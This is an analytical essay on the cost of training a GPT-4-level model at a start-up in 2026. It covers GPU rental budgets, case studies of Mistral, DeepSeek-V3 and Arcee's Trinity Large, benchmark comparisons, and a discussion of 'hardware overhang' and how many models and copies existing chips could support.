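Most developers have other uses for the remaining hours. If experiments and failed runs bring total computing to 2.2 times the final run, the project uses a third of the one-year contract. At MiniMax's ratio of 4.4, it uses two-thirds, and the developer could use the rest to serve users. Adding the full cost of the experiments to the full cost of the contract would therefore count some chip time twice.

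A start-up can sublet the GPU hours it doesn't need, as SemiAnalysis says some renters already do. If it recovers their full price, the run costs $25 million. But those extra hours cost $143 million, so a small company would be risking more money on GPU rents than it spends on training. If rents fall by a quarter before it finds a tenant, it loses $36 million. SpaceX cut its prices by about a quarter in November 2026.

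Larger companies can take on that risk more easily. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a hyperscaler signs the long lease with a neocloud and passes the chips on to an AI developer for a share of the revenue. The neocloud can then borrow against the hyperscaler's credit. *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NVIDIA began offering AI clouds large numbers of chips for a share of the rent they later earn, instead of full payment upfront. A cloud company with less of its own money at stake might accept riskier tenants, although NVIDIA's share still has to come out of the rent tenants pay.

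Very large customers get another kind of flexibility. Anthropic and Google, for example, can leave their contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period. A start-up could ask for the same terms, but it would have much less to offer in return.

### A budget for repeating GPT-4's run

The budget below is for a start-up that matches GPT-4's training compute of 2.15×10^25 FLOP on rented H100s in late 2026. It assumes that the start-up pays only for the chip time it uses, and it covers only costs incurred before the first customer. The low case uses EconoTimes' average October price for completed rentals, and the high case uses its median advertised rate for the same month.

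| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 10.8 million GPU-hours (56% utilisation) at $2.74: **$30 million** | 14.7 million GPU-hours (41% utilisation) at $3.53: **$52 million** |
| Experiments and failed runs | 0.2 times the final run: **$6 million** | 3 times the final run: **$156 million** |
| Reinforcement learning | 1% of GPT-4's computation at 20% utilisation: **$1 million** | 10% of GPT-4's computation at 5% utilisation: **$43 million** |
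| Staff for one year | 50 people at $267,000: **$13 million** | 100 people at $690,000: **$69 million** |
| Data licences and labelling | **$1 million** | **$10 million** |
| Total | **$51 million** | **$330 million** |

The amounts for experiments come from the two ends of Cottier and colleagues' range. The low salary is MiniMax's, and the high one is the top of Cottier and colleagues' salary range. The team sizes and data costs are guesses.

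Few start-ups would be lucky or unlucky on every cost. The low case leaves almost no room for a failed run, which is optimistic for a team that has never trained at this scale. At MiniMax's ratio, a $30 million final run would come with about $100 million of other R&D computing. Adding the low case's staff and data costs would bring the total to nearly $150 million.

Halving the hourly rent would cut the low total by 36% and the high total by 38%, because staff and data costs would not change. The start-up would save far more by avoiding failed experiments. In the high case, experiments and failed runs cost three times as much as the final run.

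A one-year contract for 8,192 H100s at $2.74 per GPU-hour would cost $197 million, raising the computing bill in the low case and reducing it in the high case. The low case needs only 13 million of the contract's 72 million GPU-hours, so its bill would rise from $37 million to $197 million unless the start-up could use or sublet the rest. The high case needs 71 million GPU-hours, nearly all of the contract's supply, and would save about $54 million compared with paying the advertised rate.

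## Start-ups that have trained models at GPT-4's level

In July 2023, Patel and Wong expected companies including Inflection and Character to match GPT-4 soon. Inflection had nearly matched it by March 2024. Character gave up training large models later that year, after Google hired its founders. Other start-ups have since passed GPT-4's scores on standard tests using only a small fraction of its computation.

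MMLU is the only test with published scores for all the models below. It has about 14,000 four-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing would get about 25% right, and OpenAI reported 86.4% for the original GPT-4. MMLU is a crude measure of capability but good enough for a first comparison.

### Inflection, Zhipu and Mistral

Within a year of GPT-4's release, three start-ups had trained models using about half as much computation as GPT-4's training took. All three had raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

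Inflection, the Californian company behind the chatbot Pi, had raised about $1.5 billion by the middle of 2023 and was planning a cluster of 22,000 H100s. That November it announced Inflection-2, which it trained in 8-bit arithmetic on 5,000 H100s, using about 10^25 FLOP. The model scored 79.6% on MMLU.

Inflection did not publish the cost of its training run. If its chips reached the 29.5% utilisation that NVIDIA's cluster reached in 8-bit training in January 2024, the run would have taken about 4.8 million GPU-hours, or 40 days. At the one-year contract prices of late 2023, that would have cost $13 million to $16 million, around 1% of what the company had raised.

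In March 2024 Inflection released Inflection-2.5. The company said the model averaged more than 94% of GPT-4's performance across its tests and used 40% as much training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of the staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models, and what remained of the company turned to business customers. Inflection could easily afford its training runs, but its chatbot, Pi, was free and earned almost nothing, and the company would have needed far more money to keep up with OpenAI and Google.

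Zhipu, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, raised more than 2.5 billion yuan (about $340 million) in 2023 and released GLM-4 in January 2024. GLM-4 scored 81.5% on MMLU. Zhipu did not disclose the training cost or the chips it used, and the usual figure for the training computation, about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, is an outside estimate. Zhipu said it used about 10 trillion tokens, so the estimate implies about 200 billion active parameters. If GLM-4 had only 130 billion parameters, like Zhipu's 2022 model, its training would have taken 7.8×10^24 FLOP.

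Mistral, a Paris company founded in the spring of 2023, had raised about €490 million when it released Mistral Large in February 2024. The model scored 81.2% on MMLU. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that training had cost less than €20 million, or about $22 million. Seven months earlier, SemiAnalysis had predicted almost exactly that cost for a full repeat of GPT-4's training run.

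It is less clear how much computation Mistral got for the money. The usual estimate of 1.1×10^25 FLOP appears to have been calculated from the cost. At €1.90 an hour, €20 million rents 10.5 million H100-hours, which supply 1.1×10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation. At the 56% that SemiAnalysis assumed, the same hours would supply 2.1×10^25 FLOP, as much as GPT-4's training used. Mistral's cost therefore supports the forecast of what a start-up might spend, but we can't tell from it whether that was enough for a GPT-4-scale run.

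Mistral probably reached GPT-4's scale in July 2024 with Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI estimates took roughly 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train. Mistral had raised another €600 million the month before.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

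6 × (3.7×10^10 parameters) × (1.48×10^13 tokens) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

That is less than a sixth of GPT-4's computation, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, two points above GPT-4.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and later tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. At $2.74, the average price of completed H100 rentals in October 2026, the same hours would cost $7.6 million.

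DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, though some commentators doubted that the run could have been so cheap. Dividing 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the pretraining GPU-hours gives about 3.4×10^14 useful operations per second for each chip. This is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, or 17% of its 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in 8 bits. Neither percentage is unusually high. Anyone can download the model and check its size, but outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of training tokens.

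DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to overlap communication with arithmetic, partly to make up for the H800's slow connections. Even so, each chip ran at only about two-fifths of the 8-bit speed NVIDIA later measured on H100s with a dense Llama model. The run was cheap mainly because it needed so few operations. At the same speed, GPT-4's 2.15×10^25 FLOP would have taken about 17 million H800-hours and cost $35 million.

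The $5.576 million covers only the final training. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which test one change at a time. The figure also leaves out salaries and data. Tuning took only 5,000 GPU-hours, about two and a half hours on the whole cluster, partly because DeepSeek-V3 learned reasoning from another DeepSeek model in the R1 series. The table of costs doesn't include training that model.

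The costs DeepSeek excluded were probably several times the cost it published. If its experiments were as large relative to its final run as MiniMax's, its computing for V3 cost about $25 million in total. If the ratio was the same as OpenAI's, the total was $58 million. The report also lists about 200 contributors. Employing 100 people for a year at MiniMax's average research salary would cost $27 million, nearly five times the cost of the final run.

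In January 2025 an argument broke out over how much DeepSeek had spent. Garfinkle (2026) recalls in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* that reports of a top model trained for under $6 million challenged the belief that new models cost billions. SemiAnalysis replied that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on GPUs, though its chip count is an estimate that DeepSeek has not confirmed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a competitor, argued that DeepSeek's spending as a company was not vastly different from that of American labs.

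Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict the $5.576 million. A company can own half a billion dollars' worth of chips and use a small part of them for two months to train one model. The published figure is a fair guide to the cost of renting chips to repeat a run whose recipe is already known, but not to what a new company must spend to find such a recipe.

DeepSeek also had advantages that most start-ups lack. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022, and it already employed engineers who knew how to run large clusters. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research from its own profits, so DeepSeek did not have to raise money from outside investors before the training run or earn revenue soon afterwards. A start-up without such a parent would have to rent or buy 2,048 chips. Buying that many H100s with their servers and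 network would cost about $63 million, at about $31,000 per chip.

### Arcee's bet on Trinity Large

Arcee AI is a much more ordinary start-up. Mark McQuade and two co-founders started the San Francisco company in 2023, and until 2025 it mostly adapted other developers' models for business customers. According to VentureBeat, it has 30 employees and had raised just under $50 million by early 2026, including a $24 million round in 2024. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that 64 H100s had been enough for its earlier work.

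McQuade saw an opening when Meta seemed to be losing interest in open-weight models. He told Garfinkle that he "bet the company" on training new models from scratch. Arcee had $30 million in the bank, and he decided to spend 65% to 70% of it on the training.

The largest result was Trinity Large, which Arcee released in January 2026. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, of which only 13 billion are active. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens:

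6 × (1.3×10^10 parameters) × (1.7×10^13 tokens) ≈ 1.3×10^24 FLOP

Arcee trained its model with a sixteenth of GPT-4's computation. It used about 1,300 training tokens per active parameter, while OpenAI reportedly used 46 for GPT-4. The released chat version of Arcee's model scored 87.2% on MMLU, slightly above GPT-4.

#### What the $20 million bought

Published accounts differ on what Arcee's $20 million covered. VentureBeat attributes the whole sum to the 33-day pretraining run of Trinity Large, and The Decoder also attributes it to that model. According to Arcee's own announcement, quoted by Interconnects, the $20 million covered four models over six months, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) also reports that it covered Arcee's entire 2025 line-up.

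Arcee's version fits the arithmetic much better. Running 2,048 chips for 33 days takes 1.62 million GPU-hours, so a $20 million run would have cost more than $12 per GPU-hour. Arcee trained the model around the end of 2025, before B200 rents jumped to nearly $5 an hour in the spring of 2026. The B300 costs somewhat more to rent than the B200, but even at $5 an hour the run would have cost only $8 million.

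The rest of the money had to pay for staff, data and the other models. Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini have 1 billion and 3 billion active parameters, and Atkins said Mini was mainly meant to find problems before the big run. The two models took roughly 30 and 45 days on up to 512 H200s. That is at most 920,000 GPU-hours, or $2.3 million at $2.50 an hour. The fourth model is probably AFM-4.5B, a small dense model that Arcee released in July 2025.

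Arcee rented its chips shortly before rents began to rise, so a company repeating its plan in December 2026 would pay much more. The 1.62 million hours would cost over $14 million at the B200's rent of $8.92 an hour on Ornn's index, and B300s would probably cost even more.

#### How the run went

Efficient use of its chips contributed little to Arcee's success. Each B300 did about 2.3×10^14 useful operations per second, roughly a tenth of its 16-bit peak. The true figure is somewhat higher because the formula behind this estimate leaves out part of the attention arithmetic. Still, DeepSeek's older H800s did about 50% more. NVIDIA's engineers later reached seven times Arcee's speed with DeepSeek-V3 on similar chips.

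Some of the gap comes from the design. Trinity Large sends each token to only 4 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share, so its chips spend a lot of time moving tokens for little arithmetic. Arcee had already chosen fewer, larger experts to reduce this problem. The hardware and software were also very new. Sirovatka and colleagues describe recurrent GPU faults, and they had to try test versions of PyTorch, the software library they used, to find one that ran well on B300s. A later version made training about 5% faster.

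Arcee had planned to train in 8 bits too. But in its first few attempts, the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts until others stopped being useful, and the model stopped improving. Changing one setting at a time only delayed the failure. With little time left, the team made six changes at once, including a new method of balancing the experts, twice as many dense layers at the start of the model and a return to 16-bit arithmetic. The next run was stable, but the team never found out which changes had stabilized it.

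A company with the budget for only one large run could easily have lost it at that point. Arcee's failed attempts apparently ended early enough to leave money and cluster time for another. But Sirovatka and colleagues say pretraining took most of their cluster time, so they could do only light tuning before the first release.

The claim that 30 people built Trinity Large also needs qualifying, because Arcee relied on two other companies. Prime Intellect managed the cluster, and seven of its employees are among the report's authors, including the first two. DatologyAI prepared all the training text, and the report names 30 of its people, as many as Arcee employed in total. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, mostly by having models rewrite good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. A team of Arcee's size could hardly have done this in six months without suppliers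 that already had the tools. Those suppliers may have charged less in return for a part in a well-publicised model.

$20 million is far less than a GPT-4-scale run would have cost. At the speed Arcee achieved, 2.15×10^25 FLOP would take its cluster about 535 days and 26 million GPU-hours. These estimates are too high for a model with more active parameters, which would use the chips more efficiently, but even at three times the speed the run would take six months and cost $44 million at $5 per GPU-hour.

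The table sets these start-ups side by side.

| Model and release date | Money behind the developer | Final run | FLOP | Cost and what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2, November 2023 | About $1.5 billion | 5,000 H100s, about 4.8 million GPU-hours (estimate) | 1.0×10^25 | Not published; $13–16 million in rent (estimate) |
| GLM-4, January 2024 | More than $340 million raised in 2023 | Not published | About 1.2×10^25 | Not published |
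| Mistral Large, February 2024 | About €490 million | About 10.5 million H100-hours (estimate) | About 1.1×10^25 | Under €20 million for training |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | A hedge fund's profits | 2,048 H800s, 2.8 million GPU-hours | 3.3×10^24 | $5.6 million for the final training only |
| Trinity Large, January 2026 | Just under $50 million | 2,048 B300s, 1.6 million GPU-hours | 1.3×10^24 | $20 million for four models, including salaries and data |

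### Raising the money

Arcee struggled to raise even $20 million. 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report from August, quotes McQuade as saying that almost every leading venture capital firm had turned Arcee down. Many investors doubted that a company could earn much from models it gave away. Investors who held shares in OpenAI or Anthropic repeatedly told Joe Floyd of Emergence Capital, an early investor in Arcee, that they didn't want to fund a company that might make those shares less valuable.

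AI start-ups raised $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data company PitchBook cited by 凤凰网科技, but investors put almost two-thirds of it into three companies that were already ahead: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Investors changed their minds about Arcee once it had a model to show. In September 2026 the company raised money at a valuation of $1 billion before the new investment, up from $240 million previously. A source told Garfinkle that the round was at least $150 million, which is more than seven times what Arcee spent on its first four models. The company plans to use the money for new open-weight models, among other things.

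Other American start-ups that released or planned open-weight models in 2026 had more capital from the beginning. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its first funding round, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July. Poolside released Laguna S 2.1 the same month. Reflection AI had raised more than $2 billion by August and expected to release its first open model later in the year. NVIDIA has invested in all three, and it gains when they rent or buy more of its chips.

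All three companies are aiming well beyond GPT-4, so these cases are of little use for estimating how cheaply a start-up could match it. A small company can now afford to train a GPT-4-level model, but the cases show that few investors want to fund a company that aims no higher, because customers can already download better models for free.

### How close the models are to GPT-4

The start-ups that used the most computation scored lowest on MMLU. The table also includes scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions written by specialists. The original GPT-4 scored between about 36% and 39% on it in published results.

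| Model | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 | 86.4% | about 36–39% |
| Inflection-2 | 0.47 | 79.6% | – |
| GLM-4 | about 0.56 | 81.5% | – |
| Mistral Large | about 0.5 | 81.2% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 88.5% | 59.1% |
| Trinity Large, before tuning | 0.06 | 82.6% | 43.9% |
| Trinity Large Preview, after light tuning | 0.06 | 87.2% | 63.3% |

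Inflection, Zhipu and Mistral trained their models about a year before DeepSeek and two years before Arcee. The difference in scores fits the finding that developers have learned to train better models with the same amount of computation. It also means a start-up with a fixed budget gained a lot by waiting, at least if it only wanted to match GPT-4.

The scores are not precise enough to rank models that are close together. Trinity Large Preview leads GPT-4 on MMLU by 0.8 points, or about 110 questions. Developers can change a score by more than that by rewording the prompt or changing the number of worked examples before each question. OpenAI gave GPT-4 five worked examples, and the untuned version of Trinity Large scored almost four points lower than GPT-4 with the same number.

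MMLU's questions have also been on the web since 2020, so copies or close paraphrases may be in the training text of any later model. Developers now filter and rewrite that text with exam-style tests in mind, and turning web pages into questions and answers helps train a model for multiple-choice exams. This may raise a model's score more than its usefulness.

MMLU can almost no longer distinguish between models with high scores. Researchers who rechecked a sample of its questions in 2024 estimated that about 6.5% contained errors, such as a wrong official answer, so a perfect model would score well below 100%. A model that scores 88% could be roughly equal to GPT-4 or far better. A small lead on MMLU is also little evidence that a model is better overall. In Arcee AI's published comparison, its Trinity Large Preview scores 1.7 points higher than Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on MMLU, but 5.3 points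 lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, and 6.5 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

GPQA Diamond gives better evidence that DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large have passed GPT-4 in at least some areas. DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large Preview lead GPT-4 by about 20 points or more, which is too much for chance or prompting to explain. The untuned Trinity Large may be no better than GPT-4, because the test has only 198 questions and chance can easily shift a score by six or seven points.

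GPT-4 does better on other tests. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, while Sirovatka and colleagues report 90.1% for Trinity Large before tuning. On WinoGrande, where a model works out which person or thing a sentence refers to, the scores were 87.5% and 80.8%. The comparison is fair for WinoGrande, where both developers used five worked examples, and a little less fair for HellaSwag, where OpenAI used ten. Perhaps a model with 13 billion active parameters can answer exam questions well but is weaker at this sort of common sense.

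Knowledge of obscure facts may be another weakness. Trinity Large Preview answered 24% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. DeepSeek found that V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 successor to GPT-4, on educational tests such as MMLU but behind it on English SimpleQA. Good training text can teach a small model to reason through common problems, but the model can recall a rare fact only if the text included it and the model retained it. GPT-4 could also interpret images, which neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Trinity Large can do.

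DeepSeek-V3 is clearly at GPT-4's level for most text-based work. Trinity Large Preview probably is too, though its strengths are less even. Its use by paying companies and hobbyists adds some evidence to the test results. NVIDIA reports that the model processed 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. But heavy use may partly reflect a low price, and NVIDIA has an interest in showing that models trained on its chips are popular.

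Further tuning widened Trinity Large's lead over GPT-4 in mathematics. The Preview version solved 24% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. GPT-4o had solved about 12% of the 2024 problems. Shortly before the January release, Atkins said that a reasoning version still in training was scoring in the mid-80s. Arcee later released it as Trinity-Large-Thinking. The Decoder found that it did well on tests of AI agents but lagged behind other current models in general reasoning.

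By then GPT-4 was nearly three years old, and Arcee no longer measured itself against it. McQuade told Garfinkle that Arcee was trying to catch up with Z.ai's GLM Flash.

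## Hardware overhang and the stock of existing chips

Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 B300s. By late November 2026, the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 300 times as much computing power. Its chips train and run much larger models, but SpaceX could use them for GPT-4-level models instead. Writers on AI forecasting call such a stock of chips a hardware overhang if somebody could quickly redirect it to powerful AI. With a large enough overhang, the number of GPT-4-level models and running copies could jump without anyone buying more chips.

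### Several meanings of "overhang"

The idea of a hardware overhang began as a worry about human-level AI. *Why we need friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a scenario in which computers keep getting cheaper while the software for human-like intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time somebody writes it, cheap computing power is so plentiful that AIs copied onto it soon outnumber people.

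The philosopher Nick Bostrom also used the idea in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI that far surpasses humans. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide, sums up the book's framework as a fraction:

growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because adding computers is an easy way to improve the system.

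AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a similar definition in *Hardware overhang*. The term means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. Many more systems would then probably follow soon after the first. If the software came before the hardware was cheap, the first systems would be expensive and would stay rare for a while.

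Critics doubted that so much hardware would sit unused. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* expected a project close to human-level AI to be using a lot of hardware already, if hardware was cheap and could partly make up for poor software. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that any promising AI would already be running on about as much hardware as its developers could get. GPT-4 fits the critics' view, since OpenAI reportedly used more than 20,000 chips for three months on methods that later developers greatly improved.

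Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, September 2023) uses the term differently. It defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable, especially by scaling up training, if they wanted to and were allowed to. This overhang can be large even if nobody has invented the software for human-level AI, for example after a government has limited the size of training runs for several years.

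Stein-Perlman had argued earlier that year in *Taboo "compute overhang"* that people should avoid the term or define it every time. Researchers were using it in several ways. The most common definition among friends Stein-Perlman asked was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman considered this definition useless, because with good enough methods human-level AI would need very little hardware. A forecaster needs to know how much hardware a developer uses or could use, which the global supply doesn't show.

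Some readers wanted to keep the idea. One thought it worth asking how likely researchers are to find an easy insight that would let them build human-level AI with far less computation than the largest training runs use. Another listed at least six of their own uses for the term, including the chance that a few people far from the biggest computers make a breakthrough. A third proposed separate terms for the slack before human-level AI exists and the slack that such an AI could exploit afterwards by improving its own methods.

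I think Stein-Perlman is right about the word "overhang", at least for GPT-4-level models. Whether there is one depends on the definition, so it's more useful to ask how many such models the existing chips could train, how many copies they could run and who can get hold of the chips.

### GPT-4-scale runs on the chips that exist

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, Epoch AI, December 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. The site could do about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI needed for one.

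Epoch AI gives the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, this is the total peak 8-bit speed of the chips divided by the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. Epoch AI puts Fairwater Atlanta at 370,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. Lee counted in 16-bit arithmetic, and a utilisation of about 50% reproduces the estimate:

370,000 × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.50 × 2.63×10^6 seconds ≈ 4.8×10^26 FLOP a month

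That is 23 times Epoch AI's figure of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Utilisation of 50% is good but plausible for H100s. The site could do only 16 runs a month at the 34% OpenAI reportedly reached with GPT-4. The table repeats the calculation for other sites that have been the largest or may soon be.

| Data centre | Date | H100-equivalents | Runs a month at 50% utilisation | Runs a month at 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
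| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | October 2025 | 370,000 | 23 | 16 |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 92 | 62 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 (forecast) | 3,500,000 | 218 | 148 |

Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double Fairwater Atlanta's figure by the end of 2026. By late November, according to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had four times Fairwater Atlanta's earlier capacity. The table may overstate the number of runs at sites with many Rubin chips, because Rubin improved much more in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. A site with only Rubin chips would do fewer than half the 16-bit runs estimated from its H100-equivalents.

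Companies built these sites for larger models, but a large cluster is easy to divide into smaller ones. The 8,192 H100s in SemiAnalysis's 2023 forecast would be about 0.6% of Colossus 2. A developer that postponed training one model of Grok-3's size could use the same computation for 22 GPT-4-scale runs.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. At 50% utilisation, they could do about 1,000 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. The real number is lower because some chips are in groups too small or too poorly connected for such a run, but it would still be far more than anyone has a use for.

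### More models from the same chips

The same chips can train more models if each model only has to match GPT-4's capability, rather than use as much training compute. Fairwater Atlanta's 370,000 H100-equivalents supply about 270 million GPU-hours a month. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. The site could therefore repeat that run about 97 times a month, compared with 23 runs using as much compute as GPT-4's.

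DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth of GPT-4's computation, but at DeepSeek's 35% utilisation, Fairwater Atlanta could train it only about four times as often as GPT-4. Low utilisation reduces the number of runs even more for Trinity Large, which took a sixteenth of GPT-4's computation. Arcee used about a tenth of its chips' peak speed, and at that rate Fairwater Atlanta could repeat the run only about 73 times a month.

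The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since September 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. If the computation needed for a given capability also falls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8 a year, the largest site could train five to nine times as many GPT-4-level models each year as it could the year before.

*Computing Overhang*, an online encyclopedia entry, also uses the term "overhang" for a situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. In chess, for example, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994, so that processor was fast enough for champion-level chess before anyone had written the software.

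By hippke's measurements, modern chess algorithms need about a hundredth of the computation older ones did, and hippke suggests that future algorithms might use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently. Such gains are possible for language models, but chess is weak evidence for them. Even among chess programs, hippke found that those based on neural networks, as language models are, lost more of their strength on slow hardware than classical ones did.

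### From one trained model to many copies

When a training run ends, the developer still has the cluster and can use it to run the finished model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about two. For a model with N active parameters, trained on D tokens, the computation used in training could instead generate:

6 × N × D ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D tokens

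At the same utilisation as in training, the cluster could run the model for as long as training took and generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute per token for both training and inference.

For GPT-4, three times 13 trillion tokens is 39 trillion. If the cluster is the forecast's 8,192 H100s and training takes 55 days:

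39×10^12 tokens ÷ (55 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 8 million tokens a second

At 40 tokens a second for each answer, a comfortable reading speed, that would serve about 200,000 users at the same moment.

In practice, the chips would do much less, because they must reread the parameters from memory for each token. They can use each read for many users at once, but memory must also hold every user's conversation, which limits how many users they can serve together. Sharing reads is harder with a mixture of experts, because different users' tokens go to different experts and together may need nearly all of the model's parameters.

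devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, assumed that an H100 generates 2,000 tokens a second with a model of 70 billion parameters. That takes 2.8×10^14 operations a second, or 28% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Denain and Wu's assumption for reinforcement learning, where generating text takes most of the computing, was 5% to 20%. The table applies these rates to GPT-4 on 8,192 H100s.

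| Utilisation when running the model | Tokens a second | Answers at once, at 40 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 56%, as in the training forecast | 8.1 million | 200,000 |
| 28% | 4.1 million | 100,000 |
| 20% | 2.9 million | 72,000 |
| 5% | 0.7 million | 18,000 |

Other rough estimates fall near the bottom of this range. Creative Strategies' *We Do Not Have Enough Compute* estimates that 100,000 chips of the H100's generation can handle 250,000 to 500,000 requests at once. At that rate, 8,192 chips would handle about 20,000 to 41,000 at once.

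These answers come from at most about 180 copies of the model, not 100,000, because that is all the whole cluster could hold. Each copy writes hundreds of answers at a time. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, so one copy needs the memory of at least 45 H100s. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 could run on about eight GPUs, but if the leaked size is right, the parameters wouldn't fit on eight H100s even at 4 bits each.

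Chip makers have been reducing the shortfall. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so improving either can let chips produce more tokens without a higher peak speed.

Devrandom applied similar arithmetic to human-level AI. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, the cluster could run 1.2 million instances of the model at 40 tokens a second each. If the same ratio held for a human-level model, its training cluster could run about a million instances as soon as training finished. The critics' objection that developers don't leave hardware unused doesn't apply to this version of the overhang, because the chips are busy with training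 until the model is ready.

Readers disagreed about what a million copies could achieve. One thought the evidence as of 2024 suggested that 100,000 instances of GPT-4 would not be as smart as a hypothetical GPT-7. Another expected identical copies to share blind spots. Others replied that identical copies have an advantage over human workers, because an improvement to one can go straight to the rest. By 2026, software engineers often had many agents working at once, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Extra copies are clearly useful for work that people can divide up, whether or not they form a smarter system.

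After the training run, a start-up with a one-year contract for 8,192 chips would be more likely to run short of users than of capacity to serve them. Trinity Large Preview, a popular free model, handled 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first two months there, an average of about 640,000 a second. Most were probably text that users sent in, which takes less chip time than generating answers. That much use would take up only a sixth of the cluster's capacity at 28% utilisation.

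An open-weight release removes that limit because other companies can run the model on their own chips. Stein-Perlman, in a comment published by AI Impacts, noted that people had also used "overhang" to mean that running a model is cheap compared with training it. One training run can then produce a capability that nobody had before, and anyone with the parameters can run many copies of the model. For a company that only wants to use a GPT-4-level model, the cost of training one no longer matters much.

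### Why a start-up can't simply use these chips

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chip industry had plenty of slack. Second Thoughts notes that factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. The world's supply of AI computing has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

By the spring of 2026, that slack had turned into a shortage, and Second Thoughts found enough demand to keep every available chip in use, old or new. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that leading developers worried they had spent too little on computing.

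Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest were also in use. Other companies were using them to run open-weight models, generate images and video, and choose which posts and advertisements people see. Google and Meta kept a large part of their own chips for work outside their main AI labs.

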